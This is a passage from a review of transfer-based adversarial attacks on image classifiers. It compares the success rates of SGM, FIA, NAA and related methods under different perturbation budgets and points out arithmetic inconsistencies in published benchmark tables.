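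A budget of 16 can leave a visible pattern, especially on smooth areas such as sky. TA-Bench uses 8 as its main budget to keep the changes almost imperceptible, but this makes both methods much less successful. When they are combined with I-FGSM, SGM's average success rate falls from 50.5% at 16 to 27.4% at 8, and FIA's falls from 55.6% to 31.5%. The budget can also change the ranking. NAA is slightly weaker than FIA at 8 (29.7% against 31.5%) but much stronger at 16 (69.6% against 55.6%).

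Attacks with the same budget also produce images that differ in how natural they look. Zhao and colleagues compared the images on five measures of image quality, and almost every transfer attack did worse than PGD. The budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, but one attack may use the full amount nearly everywhere while another leaves many pixels almost unchanged. Some of an attack's advantage over PGD may therefore come from a stronger perturbation.

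### Errors in published tables

Some of the printed numbers are wrong. In the benchmark's table of feature-level attacks, FIA's printed average is 38.6%, but the thirteen figures in its row average 41.0%. ILA's printed average is 37.7%, but its row averages 39.4%, and DANAA's is 56.6%, but its row averages 55.1%. The printed averages for MI-FGSM, SGM and P2FA match their rows.

FIA's printed average doesn't match the entries in its row. The printed average puts FIA 0.3 points above MI-FGSM and below NAA, which has 40.5%, while the average calculated from the entries puts it 2.7 points above MI-FGSM and slightly above NAA. Either the printed average or the entries could be wrong. If the printed average is right, the thirteen entries are too high by 31 points in total, enough to change the conclusion for any single victim. Success rates for individual victims are still more useful than the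 averages, which include the surrogate.

The extended SGM paper by Wang, Mo and colleagues has three problems in its reported results. One row of results for ViT-B duplicates another, so at least one of the two attacks has no usable result there. The text and the table give different success rates for a targeted attack on ConViT-B, 39.02% and 23.46%. The 99.98% reported on ResNet-152 is implausible. These problems affect individual entries but not the general pattern, since SGM's gains also appear in the other rows and in all three independent evaluations.

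Zhao and colleagues report two success rates for SGM from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 90.3% in one table and 79.1% in another. PGD reached 79.6%, so SGM either beat it by almost 11 points or did slightly worse. The higher figure is more plausible, because SGM beat PGD by 10 to 12 points on each of the other three undefended target models. Using that figure would raise SGM's average in their tests from 62.3% to 65.1%, still 21 points below FIA's.
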